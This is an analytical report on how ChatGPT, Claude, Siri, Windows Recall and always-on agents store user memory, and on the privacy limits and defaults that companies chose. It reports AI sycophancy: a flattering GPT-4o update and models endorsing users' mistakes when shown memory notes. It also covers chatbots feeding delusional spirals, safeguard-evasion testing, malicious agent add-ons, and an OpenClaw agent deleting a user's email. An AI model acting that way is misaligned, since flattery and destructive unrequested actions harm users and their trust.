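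Some 28% of the entries contained personal data as European law defines it, though names were the most common kind, which makes the figure less alarming than it sounds. Seven per cent contained data in the law's specially protected categories, which include health and religion. Health information appeared in the notes of 35% of the participants. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information on its own initiative. But 7% of the 2,050 entries is about 140, and users had requested only 84 entries of any kind, so at least 50 sensitive entries would have been saved without a request. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o did the labelling, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 entries.

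The researchers also found psychological information in 52% of entries. This label covers a fear of failure in career decisions, but also a wish to sleep better or a liking for a band. Nearly three quarters of the psychological entries recorded desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals, and only 14% recorded emotions. The labels were more reliable here, with 93% agreement between GPT-4o and the annotators.

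Most notes reflected what people had written. GPT-4o, which checked the notes against each user's wider history, rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. After someone asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana. Some of the apparently unsupported notes came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. ChatGPT also saved details of doubtful lasting value, including a change to a fictional character's occupation.

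Dash and colleagues tried a way to protect users that doesn't need OpenAI's cooperation. They trained smaller models to rewrite a prompt before it reaches ChatGPT, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about strategies for quitting. Over 94% of the rewritten prompts no longer tied the sensitive information to the user. However, a person who wants personal advice gets an answer to a less personal question.

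The sample was small and unusual. Participants had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use, nearly three quarters were men, and two thirds were under 35. Most lived in the United States or western Europe. People with very private chats may have declined to donate them, in which case the study would understate how much sensitive material ChatGPT saves. The study covered notes that ChatGPT wrote during conversations, not the profiles that dreaming produces in the background.

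### What users asked for, and what the default gave them

Sam Altman wrote on the day the free version came out in June 2025 that "memory has probably become my favorite feature in chatgpt", according to Neowin. Republic World (2025) later quoted him as saying, "People want memory." The first remark is about his own taste, and the second is an executive's summary of what users want. In its announcements of the four versions, OpenAI did not say how many people turned memory off, or how many went back to saved notes after the 2026 change.

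Even those numbers would be hard to interpret, because a person who leaves a default alone may like it or may never have thought about it. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), an interview study that focused on ChatGPT, found that people wanted the tailored replies that memory makes possible but had different ideas of what it was. Some thought it lasted only for the current conversation, others thought it was part of the model's training data, and some said they did not understand it. Someone who believes that ChatGPT forgets everything when a chat ends has no reason to look for a way to turn memory off. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, users also need both memory settings enabled to receive their annual review, which gives them a reason to leave memory on.

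The Dash study offers an indirect measure of active demand for memory. Of its 80 participants, 25 had asked ChatGPT to remember something at least once. That is a substantial minority, but the participants were heavy ChatGPT users. The other 55 may have been indifferent to memory or content with what ChatGPT saved automatically.

OpenAI has published one figure about a choice users made themselves. People who connect medical records to ChatGPT's Health feature can choose whether it must ask before using them. In September 2026, OpenAI said that more than 70% already let ChatGPT use the data without asking each time, and gave this as its reason for making that the usual default for new connections. This is better evidence than Altman's remarks, but it concerns permission to use connected data, not how long ChatGPT remembers things. People who connect their medical records are also probably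 more willing than most to share data. The new default applies to anyone who doesn't change the setting, including some who would have preferred to be asked.

Users complained after the larger upgrades. Willison (2025) objected to the April 2025 version in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* and wrote that the closest thing to an official announcement he could find was a post on social media. After the 2026 version, Deltarune argued in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, that an automatic summary could not preserve exact details and exceptions as a list of notes does. Others in the thread had used saved notes to store writing rules or work procedures and found that ChatGPT now recalled them only in outline. One reported that replies had become more "overly agreeable", which fits the experiments on condensed profiles but is a single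 user's impression.

A forum representative replied that the summary was not intended to replace saved memories. But OpenAI had called them the "legacy" system in its release note, which the posters had noticed. OpenAI kept the old list as an option.

The forum posters asked for notes that they could pin, edit one by one and keep indefinitely, so a retention limit would have made their problem worse. They objected to ChatGPT deciding what mattered. One poster had stayed with ChatGPT instead of moving to a rival such as Claude because saved notes gave them control, and a more automatic replacement weakened that reason to stay. This handful of posters cannot represent ChatGPT's users, and people who complain about a memory feature tend to be those who rely on it.

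There is fair evidence that some users want an assistant to remember what they ask it to remember. The evidence that they want it to compile a profile without being asked is weaker, because OpenAI made that the default and has not reported how many people opted out.

### Reports of delusional conversations

Some users blame the April 2025 change for "delusional spirals". Journalists have documented these cases, in which long exchanges with a chatbot feed conspiracy theories, a belief that the AI has become conscious, or other false ideas. CBS News interviewed a screenwriter named Small, who had used ChatGPT almost daily for about a year and a half before noticing a shift in its replies that April. Small said many people she had met with similar experiences "started to spiral because of that memory change".

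Memory could contribute by carrying a false belief from one chat into the next. Without persistent memory, each new chat gives the user an accidental fresh start, which can interrupt the belief. In the experiments on sycophancy, notes about a user could also make some models endorse the user's mistakes more often.

The timing does not establish the cause, because OpenAI also changed the model that month. In late April it released a GPT-4o update so flattering that Altman admitted the model was "glazing" too much, and OpenAI soon withdrew the update. Futurism's *Mirror Mirror* reports that people who went through such crises have pointed to both changes, and that similar crises have involved Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Character.AI.

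There were also warning signs before the memory upgrade that let ChatGPT draw on every past chat. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March 2025. The senders said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe to them. The emails do not rule out a role for memory, because ChatGPT already had saved notes.

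*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 affected users. Around half of the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and around half had discussed whether the AI was sentient. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the mean was about 82, so some must have been extremely long. A delusion can grow within a single long chat without any persistent memory. Most of the chats (81%) were with GPT-4o, although the researchers could not identify the model for nine users. Because OpenAI had made GPT-4o too flattering, it is hard to separate the model's influence from that of memory using these logs. Running the same conversations with and without information from earlier chats would test the effect of memory directly.

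OpenAI has defended its safety work and says its newer models are less sycophantic, according to Futurism. That may be true, but *DelusionEval* (2026) found that current chatbots still showed behaviours associated with delusional spirals. It tested them on 677 histories built from the transcripts of 18 people who reported such spirals. The test supplies the conversation, so it measures how models behave within a chat, not what cross-chat memory adds.

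OpenAI's response focused on the model and left cross-chat memory in place. Weeks after withdrawing the flattering update, it extended a version of that memory to free users. Users can turn it off, but OpenAI says ChatGPT may still draw on some context for safety or security reasons in rare, high-risk cases.

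## Claude's memory, from search on request to on by default

Anthropic puts more public emphasis on safety than most of its rivals, and it gave its chatbot, Claude, memory later and with tighter limits. Maginative's *Anthropic Brings Project-Based Memory to Paid Claude Users* puts Claude 18 months behind ChatGPT. Over the following year, Anthropic loosened most of its limits for individual users, although it made the default for business customers stricter. It had seemed more likely than most large AI companies to keep a limit that its rivals lacked.

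### Five steps in a year

On 11 August 2025, Anthropic began letting subscribers on some paid plans ask Claude to search their old chats. Engadget's *Claude can now reference past chats, if you want it to* pointed out that Claude did this only on request and built no profile of the user, whereas ChatGPT by then drew on every past conversation. Business Today (2025) reported that an Anthropic spokesperson emphasised the same difference.

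The difference ended a month later, when Anthropic introduced automatic memory on Team, its plan for smaller organisations, on 11 September and on Enterprise a week after that, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. Claude summarised a user's chats once a day, and the application added the summary to new chats. A month is a short time to build such a system, so Anthropic was probably already working on it in August, and search on request looks more like a first stage than a principle that Anthropic abandoned.

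Individual subscribers on the Max plan got automatic memory on 23 October 2025, and those on the cheaper Pro plan got it over the next two weeks. Free users got it on 2 March 2026. In July, Anthropic replaced the daily summary with separate entries that Claude updates during a conversation. On 25 August, it merged chat memory with the memory of Cowork, its agent for office tasks. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* confirmed that memory was on by default for all individual plans, including the free one.

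It is unclear when that default changed. In October 2025, memory was off by default. MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users* describes free users turning it on in their settings in March 2026. But Glennon, a technology specialist at Syracuse University, wrote in *Claude Has a Memory. Here’s How to Use It* that Claude had been building a picture of its users "quietly, in the background" since the March release. The date matters because a change in March would have coincided with a rush of new users.

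The merger with Cowork extended memory from a system that answers questions to one that carries out tasks. In Anthropic's example, someone plans a conference in chat, and Cowork already has the headcount, city and speakers when it prepares the budget. Users cannot keep memory on in chat while blocking it in Cowork, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026). They can partly avoid this by running Cowork sessions on their own computer, because those sessions do not use memory. When Anthropic published its guide to building always-on agents in November 2026, it was also previewing its own agent, Duet. Anthropic's *Claude Duet* promises that the agent will have a user's existing memory "from the first message".

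### What Anthropic tested before the wider release

In its September 2025 announcement, *Bringing memory to teams at work*, Anthropic said that memory raised new safety considerations. It said it had designed the feature for work, aiming to avoid sensitive conversations, and would keep testing before offering memory to more people.

The tests Anthropic described in October covered sensitive topics related to wellbeing, along with unusual cases. According to BGR's *Claude Memory Is Now Available To Pro And Max Subscribers*, Anthropic examined whether memory could reinforce harmful patterns in conversations, make Claude too accommodating (a problem close to sycophancy), or help people get around its safeguards.

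Anthropic said that some of Claude's answers had fallen short in testing and that it had adjusted the memory feature in response, according to Engadget's *Claude can now compartmentalize as part of a major memory upgrade*. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025) made the stronger claim that the testing confirmed memory would not cause such harms. In these statements, Anthropic gave no failure rates, number of test conversations or description of the adjustments, so an outsider cannot tell whether the problems were rare or common, or how far the changes reduced them.

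Independent experiments suggest that the risk of over-accommodation was real. Bensal and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came out four months after the October release, adopted users' mistaken moral claims far more often when it saw notes from Mem0, another company's memory system. Because the notes didn't come from Anthropic's system, the result does not show that Anthropic's adjustments failed. It does show that a user's remembered opinions could sway the model. The model's behavior therefore depends heavily on how the memory system selects and words its entries.

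Anthropic replaced that system in July 2026, so the October tests provide little information about the current one. For the new version, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says only that the company applies safeguards and conducts evaluations.

### Moving a memory from one chatbot to another

Anthropic already had an experimental way to import and export memories in September 2025, as VentureBeat reported. On 2 March 2026, it launched a guided import tool on the same day as free memory. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes the steps:

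1. The user opens Claude's memory settings, starts an import and copies a prompt that Anthropic has written.
2. The user pastes the prompt into the old chatbot. It asks for every stored memory and anything else the chatbot has learned from past conversations, in the user's own words where possible. It specifically requests personal details, projects, preferred tools and instructions about how to respond. It also tells the chatbot to omit nothing and to confirm whether the list is complete.
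3. The user copies the answer, removes anything they would prefer not to move, and pastes the rest into Claude.
4. Claude extracts the main points and saves them as entries that the user can review.

The rival company doesn't have to cooperate, because its chatbot produces the export as an ordinary reply. But the chatbot may leave things out, and the user has no complete record to check the reply against. Anthropic calls the import feature experimental and warns that Claude may also fail to keep personal details unrelated to work, even though the prompt is meant to collect details about the user's family and interests.

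The tool appeared during a surge of new users that had already begun. Claude had reached the top of Apple's App Store the weekend before. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links this to anger at OpenAI over a Pentagon contract, which OpenAI signed after Anthropic had refused the military's terms. By then, the number of active free users had risen by more than 60% since the start of the year, and daily sign-ups had quadrupled. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* reports that paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026, with the steepest rise from late January through February.

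After the launch, 9to5Google reported that more than a million people a day were signing up. The tool may have contributed to the sign-ups or led some new users to stay. The sign-up figures don't measure its effect, because they don't include how many people imported a memory or whether those people stayed longer than similar people who did not.

### Whether portability weakens lock-in

Users lose less by switching AI assistants if they can take their saved memories with them. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* makes this its main selling point, promising new users that the "first conversation feels like your hundredth".

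Competitors can use the same technique against Anthropic. Google introduced an import tool for its Gemini chatbot on 26 March 2026 (Sanglaji, 2026, *Make the switch*). It uses a similar prompt and can also import a user's whole chat history as a file. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains how to download that history from ChatGPT and Claude. The tool was not available at launch in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area.

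Memory portability removes only part of the work of switching assistants, because a pasted list does not carry over a user's connected apps or scheduled tasks. People who use an assistant for more than conversation have more to set up again elsewhere. Five months after both import tools had appeared, The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* still described accumulated context as what makes switching difficult.

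Memory also spreads when users can move it between assistants. In July 2026, Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* told readers to turn on Claude's memory before importing anything. After a user pastes a profile into Claude, both companies hold it unless the user deletes it from ChatGPT. A retention limit at one company would not apply to the copy at the other. An assistant without memory cannot store an import, so it is less attractive to people switching from a rival.

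The portability tools clearly put copies of existing profiles into more products. They probably also reduced lock-in, though that effect is unmeasured. A company deciding whether to keep a persistence limit therefore has less to gain from accumulating memories, because customers can take them elsewhere, but more to lose by offering no memory at all.

### The limits that remained

Comparing Anthropic's rules for the older memory system with those of August 2026 shows which limits it loosened.

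| Limit | First automatic version | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Default for individuals | Off (October 2025) | On |
| Default for businesses | Available unless an Enterprise administrator disabled it | Off until the organisation allows it and the user turns it on |
| Subject matter | Work | Everyday context, including people and places in the user's life |
| Sensitive topics | Anthropic designed memory to avoid them | Excluded unless the user turns them on |
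| Deleting a chat | Claude removed its contents from memory within a day | Memories from the chat stay until the user deletes them |
| Projects | Each has a separate memory | Each has a separate memory |
| Incognito chats | Add nothing to memory | Add nothing to memory |

The change to deletion weakens an existing retention limit. Under the older system, a memory disappeared when the chat it came from expired or the user deleted it. Now the memory remains after the chat is gone, including for business customers. Anthropic also says it keeps memories in line with its chat retention policies, but does not explain how the two rules fit together.

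By default, Claude does not save memories about sensitive topics, including health, race, religion, politics and gender identity. The first time it declines to save something sensitive, it shows a notice that lets the user allow such memories. If the user allows them, Claude displays a notice whenever it saves one, and it removes them if the user later turns the setting off. Claude won't save some information even if the user asks, including government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status.

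These exclusions apply only to memory. On paid plans, Claude can still search old chats when asked, through a separate setting that is on by default. Anthropic says this search excludes incognito chats but lists no exception for sensitive topics, so a conversation about an illness may be searchable even if it leaves no entry in memory. Anthropic still keeps incognito chats for 30 days by default, and organisations can export those of their employees.

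It is unclear how well Claude follows the rule on sensitive topics. OpenAI had a similar policy, but Dash and colleagues still found health information in the notes of about a third of their participants. Researchers could run the same kind of study with Claude users, since their data exports include Claude's memories.

### Why these limits survived

Most of the remaining limits on Claude's memory drive away few customers. In early 2026, a free user who wanted memory had to pay for Claude or use ChatGPT, which offered it for free. Someone who wants Claude to remember a gluten allergy can now change a setting instead of switching products. Excluding such details by default still protects people who never look at their settings.

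Separate project memories and incognito chats are also useful features. Maginative mentions a developer whose joke about dogs in pelican costumes kept resurfacing when he used ChatGPT for serious work. Willison (2025) welcomed Claude's separate project memories, but had praised OpenAI for adding the same thing a few weeks earlier. ChatGPT also has temporary chats. Because Anthropic's main rival had both limits too, their survival is weak evidence about whether a company can keep such a limit alone.

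The stricter business default fits the prediction that limits last longer where customers can demand them. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* reports that about 80% of Anthropic's business comes from companies. It forecasts that only 5.4% of US internet users will use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT. Companies have to account for the personal data their tools keep, so many would probably prefer to decide whether to use memory before it starts collecting that data. Anthropic does not offer memory to organisations that have negotiated their own data retention terms, or to those it serves under HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy, so these customers go without the feature to keep their limits on data.

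### Yielding to rivals or waiting for controls

The timing of Anthropic's decision to give free users memory supports the view that it yielded to competition. The feature arrived on the Monday after Claude overtook ChatGPT in the App Store, alongside a tool for people leaving other chatbots. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reported that the company was trying to keep its new users and that ChatGPT already gave free users memory. Anthropic announced no new safeguard in its release note for the free version, and the switch for sensitive topics came almost six months later.

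The other reading is that Anthropic always meant to offer memory widely and waited until it had suitable controls. It announced a phased release in September 2025, before the surge, and reported tests and adjustments before the next phase. It introduced incognito chats with the first automatic version of memory. In August 2026, when it confirmed that memory was on by default, it gave users an editable list of memory entries and a setting for sensitive topics. It also made the business default stricter, which it would have had little reason to do if it were only matching its rivals.

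Competition may have pushed Anthropic to make memory more widely available, and safety work may have affected how quickly it did so. The cost of computation could also explain why free users got memory last, as it did at OpenAI, though Anthropic did not give that reason.

Anthropic's internal plans would be the best evidence of whether the March release of free memory was a planned phase or a concession. It would look planned if Anthropic had set a pass mark for its safety tests and scheduled the release before the Pentagon dispute. It would look like a concession if Anthropic brought the date forward once the new users arrived, or released memory before the tests were complete. It would also help to know whether Anthropic ever held back a version that failed its tests while rivals were gaining users. Another check is whether people who had never turned memory on found it running after the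 move to the new system in 2026. If so, Anthropic changed their setting for them, and better controls alone would not explain why.

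## Siri's deletion timer and Windows Recall: products whose users wanted less memory

OpenAI and Anthropic eventually turned memory on by default for individual users. Apple and Microsoft each released a product that stores a great deal of information but has limits. Apple advertised privacy from the start, while Microsoft added most of its limits after security researchers and customers objected to Recall, a Windows feature that stores screenshots of what a person does on a PC.

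### A timer that starts at "forever"

In May 2026, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported that a new Siri app would let people keep conversations for 30 days, one year or forever. According to MacRumors' *iOS 27*, Gurman expected Apple to limit memory more tightly than most rivals, including "restrictions on what information can persist and how long it can be retained". The Next Web's *Apple’s Siri app in iOS 27 will auto-delete your chats* took this to mean that Apple would build the limits into the app, whereas other companies' temporary chats protect only people who remember to open one.

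Apple did ship the timer. It released the new assistant, Siri AI, to the public on 14 September 2026, according to *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* (Miller, 2026). In November, *Apple Keeps Your Siri AI Conversations* (Adorno, 2026) described the same three choices under a setting called Keep Conversations.

But the timer is a weak limit if its default is "forever", as it was in the developer beta. Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts*, from July, describes an app that saved every chat until the user picked a shorter period. Neither the Siri settings page in Apple's *iPhone User Guide* nor the June announcement of Siri AI by Apple (2026) mentions the timer, so the beta is the best available evidence of how the released version works. Apple could have chosen a shorter default before the release, but it markets its privacy and would probably have advertised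 the change.

Assuming the default is still "forever", iPhone owners who never change it are in the same position as ChatGPT users, whose chats are kept until they act. For this setting, Google, which makes most of its money from advertising, has chosen a stricter default than Apple, which markets its products on privacy. In 2020 Google began setting new accounts to delete web and app activity after 18 months, and it later gave Gemini chats the same default.

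Less information is available on Gurman's other point, the restrictions on what can persist. Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27*, written during the public beta, notes that Siri does not save some short requests, such as setting a timer or playing a song. Leaving these out keeps the history tidy, but they are unlikely to be the requests people most want to hide.

The old Siri was not quite ephemeral, although Tom's Guide calls it that. According to Apple's February 2026 notice *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, Apple could keep transcripts of requests for up to two years, and a small reviewed subset for longer. It filed them under a random identifier that changed several times an hour and was not linked to the user's account. The phone also kept a history. Siri AI adds a log of whole conversations that the user can reopen, and iCloud copies it to the user's other Apple devices by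 default.

### What the timer leaves in place

Siri AI learns most of what it knows about a person from sources outside its chats, such as the user's messages and emails. In Apple's examples, it finds a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message, or a hotel confirmation number in an old email. If the user has set the deletion timer to 30 days, the chat about the hotel disappears after that, but the email remains and Siri can look up the number again. Siri can also draft messages in the style the user normally uses with the recipient, such as short bullet points for a manager.

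This weakens The Next Web's warning that forgetting preferences after 30 days prevents Siri from learning from a user's history as ChatGPT or Claude can. The warning holds for things a person has told only Siri, such as a dislike of window seats. But if the information also appears in a message or a calendar, the user loses very little when Siri forgets the chat.

It also weakens the timer as a protection. The timer limits only how long chats are kept, and chats aren't Siri's main store of information, so someone can choose the shortest setting and still have an assistant that searches years of correspondence. In *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, Klosowski (2026) concludes that the new Siri is far more powerful but that this comes "at the cost of deeper access". Scientific American's *Apple's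 new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* reports that Siri now needs data that Apple had spent years walling off.

Apple places a stronger limit on what leaves the device. The phone handles many requests itself and sends harder ones to a group of servers called Private Cloud Compute. Apple says these servers retain nothing after returning the answer, and that outside experts can verify this. According to Adorno, Apple also says that it does not access the chat history and that the history stays on the device, though the second claim is oversimplified because the history can sync through iCloud.

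The timer on chats does not appear to affect web searches stored by Apple, because users control that storage through separate settings. When a request requires current information, Siri may send all or part of it to Apple, which may store what it receives, according to the company's October 2026 notice, *Search & Privacy*. Apple does not link these searches to the user's account, but it may use them to improve its search models.

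With iOS 27, Apple also began asking users to share data to improve its models, an option that is off unless the user agrees. AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026) says Apple made the change because it realistically needs customer data to make Siri AI work well. If so, trying to catch up with rivals has pushed Apple toward collecting more data.

### Why Apple can afford limits

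Apple gets about half of its revenue from the iPhone, and it does not need users' conversations to sell phones. Meta and OpenAI use conversations to choose ads, so deleting them would leave those companies with less information for doing so. Apple has some interest in advertising because Google pays it billions of dollars a year to be the default search engine in its browser. Those payments depend on how much people search, so deleting old Siri chats has little effect on them.

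Apple's design also makes it easier for the company to limit Siri's memory. Customers have already paid for the processor that handles many of the requests and the storage that holds the history. Apple also has other ways to keep customers. Someone leaving the iPhone has to replace apps, accessories and shared photo albums, and losing a year of Siri chats adds little to that.

Apple would gain so little from dropping the timer that keeping it is profitable even if customers reward the company only slightly. The timer is therefore poor evidence that a company more dependent on user data could keep a limit its rivals lack. Most people also probably leave the timer set to "forever", which makes it about the cheapest limit a company could offer.

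Apple also had a competitive reason to emphasise privacy in 2026. Siri AI arrived two years late and runs on models from Google, for which Apple reportedly pays about $1 billion a year. According to MacRumors, Apple knew that people thought it had fallen behind and planned to emphasise privacy for that reason. The Next Web calls the privacy design Apple's "competitive differentiator, and also its excuse". A company with a weaker assistant has a reason to compete on something else, but that reason could fade as the assistant improves.

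It is hard to tell whether any customers chose Siri for its limits, because Siri comes with the iPhone, which people may buy for other reasons, such as its camera. Early usage is also weak evidence, since Siri AI is a beta product that began in English only and was not initially available on iPhones in the European Union. MacRumors readers disagreed about the timer in the comments. One accused Apple of crippling itself to sell a worse product, while another saw a real market for minimal data retention. Better evidence would be the share of Siri users who shorten the timer, or a survey that recorded whether people who switched phones mentioned privacy without being prompted.

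### How Microsoft turned Recall into an opt-in feature

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a main attraction of Copilot+ PCs, a new line of computers with chips designed to run AI models. Every few seconds, Recall would save a screenshot if the screen had changed, then extract and index the text so that users could search for a recipe or chart they had seen weeks earlier. The processing would happen on the PC, and the screenshots would stay there. Microsoft planned to have Recall on by default when the first machines went on sale on 18 June.

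Keeping the data on the PC did not reassure critics. Within days, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, asked Microsoft what safeguards it had. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher and former Microsoft employee, examined an early version and found the extracted text in an ordinary, unencrypted database. Windows encrypts the whole disk, which protects a laptop stolen while switched off, but once the owner logs in, malware running under the owner's account can read whatever the owner can. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published TotalRecall, a free tool that copied and searched the database.

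Their findings made the privacy argument concrete. Malware that steals passwords normally gets only what is on the computer when it runs. With Recall, it could also have taken a record of everything the victim had looked at since buying the computer, including messages they had since deleted.

Microsoft gave way quickly. On 7 June 2024 it said that Recall would stay off unless users turned it on during setup, and that they would have to sign in with Windows Hello, which uses a face, fingerprint or PIN. Six days later it removed Recall from the launch. In September it described a redesign that encrypted the screenshots, processed them in an isolated area of memory, filtered out passwords and card numbers, and let users uninstall the feature. Volunteer testers got this version in November, and Microsoft released it to the public on 25 April 2025, eleven months after announcing Recall.

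The filter was imperfect. In a December 2024 test by the technology site Tom's Hardware, Recall saved a card number typed into a plain text file.

Some software makers decided not to depend on Microsoft's safeguards. In May 2025, the messaging app Signal began marking its window on Windows 11 as protected content, a technique also used to stop people from copying films, so that screenshots show a blank space. Signal turned this on by default even though it also blocks ordinary screenshots and can interfere with screen readers for blind users. In July, the browser Brave began reporting all its tabs to Windows as private, which keeps them out of Recall. AdGuard, which makes ad-blocking software, added its own way to block Recall the same month.

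These blocks address a problem that opt-in cannot solve, because the person who turns on Recall can consent only for themselves. Recall can still save what the other person in a conversation wrote, even if that person uses disappearing messages and has never agreed to anything. Signal's default protects both people as long as both keep it on, and it requires no action from Microsoft or the Recall user.

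Recall deletes its oldest pictures when it fills the disk space set aside for it, and users can also choose a retention limit of between 30 and 180 days. On computers that an employer manages, Recall is unavailable until an administrator allows it. This is similar to Anthropic's stricter default for business customers and fits the expectation that limits are most likely to stay in place where customers can insist on them.

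In early 2026, the news site Windows Central reported that people at Microsoft considered Recall a failure in its existing form and were looking for ways to rework the idea instead of abandoning it. This is some evidence of weak demand, but it is ambiguous. Recall runs only on Copilot+ PCs, many people first heard of it as a security scandal, and it is opt-in, so it will reach fewer people than if it were on by default.

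Recall is also weak evidence about competition. Apple and Google had no comparable feature built into their computers in 2024, so Microsoft did not lose customers to them by waiting a year. The case supports only the narrower claim that public objections can restore a limit when a company faces little pressure from rivals.

### Whether opt-in became a norm

In August 2026, two years after the objections to Recall, OpenAI introduced Computer History, a similar product for the Mac. It keeps a record of what a person does in other apps and is off until the user turns it on, the same default that Microsoft had been forced to adopt for Recall.

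That could reflect a norm. OpenAI turned on ChatGPT's chat memory by default, so the contrast suggests that it saw recording a computer as different. Microsoft's experience with Recall may have influenced it. Apple also made Siri AI opt-in. According to Apple's *Turn on and activate Siri on iPhone*, users tap "Try Siri AI (Beta)" to get it and can go back to the old version, called Siri Classic.

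There are also more ordinary explanations for making these features opt-in. Since 2019, macOS has required apps to get the user's permission before recording the screen, so no developer could start a Recall-like feature on a Mac without asking. Microsoft faced no such barrier on Windows, its own system. Apple may have chosen opt-in more because its feature is in beta than on principle, since companies often ask people to opt in to unfinished software. If OpenAI or Apple turns these features on for everyone once they work well, opt-in will have been a stage in their release, as it was for Claude's memory.

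The stronger evidence for a norm is that Microsoft kept Recall opt-in when it released the feature in 2025, even though it had already fixed the worst security flaws and could have argued that the reason for caution was gone.

Even so, the norm seems to cover only one kind of memory. Few of the people who objected to Recall objected as loudly when ChatGPT began drawing on all of a user's past chats. One reason may be that anyone can imagine a stranger scrolling through their screenshots, and Hagenah's tool let people see what that would reveal. A profile compiled from chatbot conversations is less visible, and its harms, such as overly agreeable answers, are harder to demonstrate quickly. Recall also captured material that people had never chosen to give to an AI, whereas chatbot users had at least typed their messages to one.

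The objections delayed these products and also changed them. The later ones let people choose whether to turn recording on, which Microsoft had first meant to decide for them. But companies still built such records, and the limit that survived applies only to how recording starts. Once a person has agreed, it does not restrict how much the software keeps or for how long.

Apple is testing a design that also restricts what happens after recording starts. Siri Recap, for the newest Apple Watches, listens to nearby conversations and writes a short summary. It keeps the audio from Apple, other apps and the rest of the operating system, then discards it once the summary is ready. MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026) found after two weeks that these safeguards limited the feature's usefulness. This is one reviewer's opinion of a beta, but strict filters on chatbot memory involved a similar tradeoff.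 Some risks remain even after the audio is discarded. A summary can be wrong, with no recording left to check it against, and the other people in the room may not have agreed to it.

### How many people want less memory

In *How Americans View Data Privacy* (2023), the Pew Research Center found that 81% of Americans who had heard of AI expected companies to use the information they collect in ways people would not be comfortable with. But in the same survey, 56% said they often or always click "agree" without reading a privacy policy. The 81% figure does not show how many people want a retention limit, because a worried person may still want an assistant that remembers a food allergy.

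Experiments show that the way a company asks for consent strongly affects how many people agree. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse asked people who had completed an online survey whether researchers could contact them about further health surveys. About half agreed when they had to tick a box to say yes, compared with about 96% when they had to tick a box to refuse. The question was the same in substance, so nearly half of the respondents gave whichever answer required no action.

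There could be a similar gap for memory. If Apple set the Siri timer to 30 days by default, many people would presumably leave it there, and Apple could report that most users prefer 30 days. If the default were "forever", Apple could report that most of the same people prefer that.

Small rewards can also persuade people to share personal data. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker asked students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for their friends' email addresses and offered some of them a free pizza. The offer made students much more willing to give real addresses, even those who had said they cared about privacy. An assistant that remembers the user's job and family offers a comparable reward, because it saves typing immediately, while a leak or a distorted answer may never happen.

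The best evidence that people will refuse when asked directly comes from app tracking. iPhone apps used to be able to follow a user's activity across other companies' apps and websites unless the user found the setting to stop them, and most people left that setting alone. In April 2021, Apple began requiring apps to ask permission first. A year later, the analytics firm Flurry estimated that about a quarter of users worldwide allowed tracking.

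The comparison with memory is imperfect because users lose almost nothing by refusing to be tracked, while refusing memory makes an assistant less useful. By contrast, most ChatGPT users who connected their health records let it use the data without asking each time. Both results are consistent with the idea that people accept memory for a purpose they recognise and refuse data collection that seems to benefit only a company.

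None of these studies asked people how long an AI assistant should remember them. Researchers could test this directly by giving new users one of three versions of the same assistant: one that deletes chats after 30 days, one that keeps them indefinitely, and one that makes the user choose before starting. After several months, they could compare how many people in each group had changed the setting, how often they used the assistant, and what they would give up to switch versions. Apple, Google and OpenAI could each run this test on their own products.

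## The always-on agents released in 2026

Siri's timer and Recall's opt-in setting limit what a product stores. In 2026, AI companies began selling agents that act on what they store without waiting for a new request. At the start of the year, the best-known such agent was free software that hobbyists ran on their own computers. By December, OpenAI included one in a $20 monthly subscription. None of the main products is known to stop after a set time unless its owner renews it.

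### From a hobby project to a subscription feature

OpenClaw began as a side project of Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, who published the first version in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot and renamed it twice in January 2026. The owner installs it on a computer, connects it to a language model such as Claude or GPT, and gives it instructions through a messaging app such as WhatsApp. By default, a timer prompts the model every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs doing. OpenClaw keeps its memories in text files on the owner's machine, where the owner can read, edit or delete them.

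By early February 2026, OpenClaw had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Developers use stars much like bookmarks, so the number reflects interest, and many of those developers may never have run the program. That month, the security firm Koi reported that 341 of the 2,857 add-ons it checked in OpenClaw's public directory were malicious. OpenClaw was also the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email.

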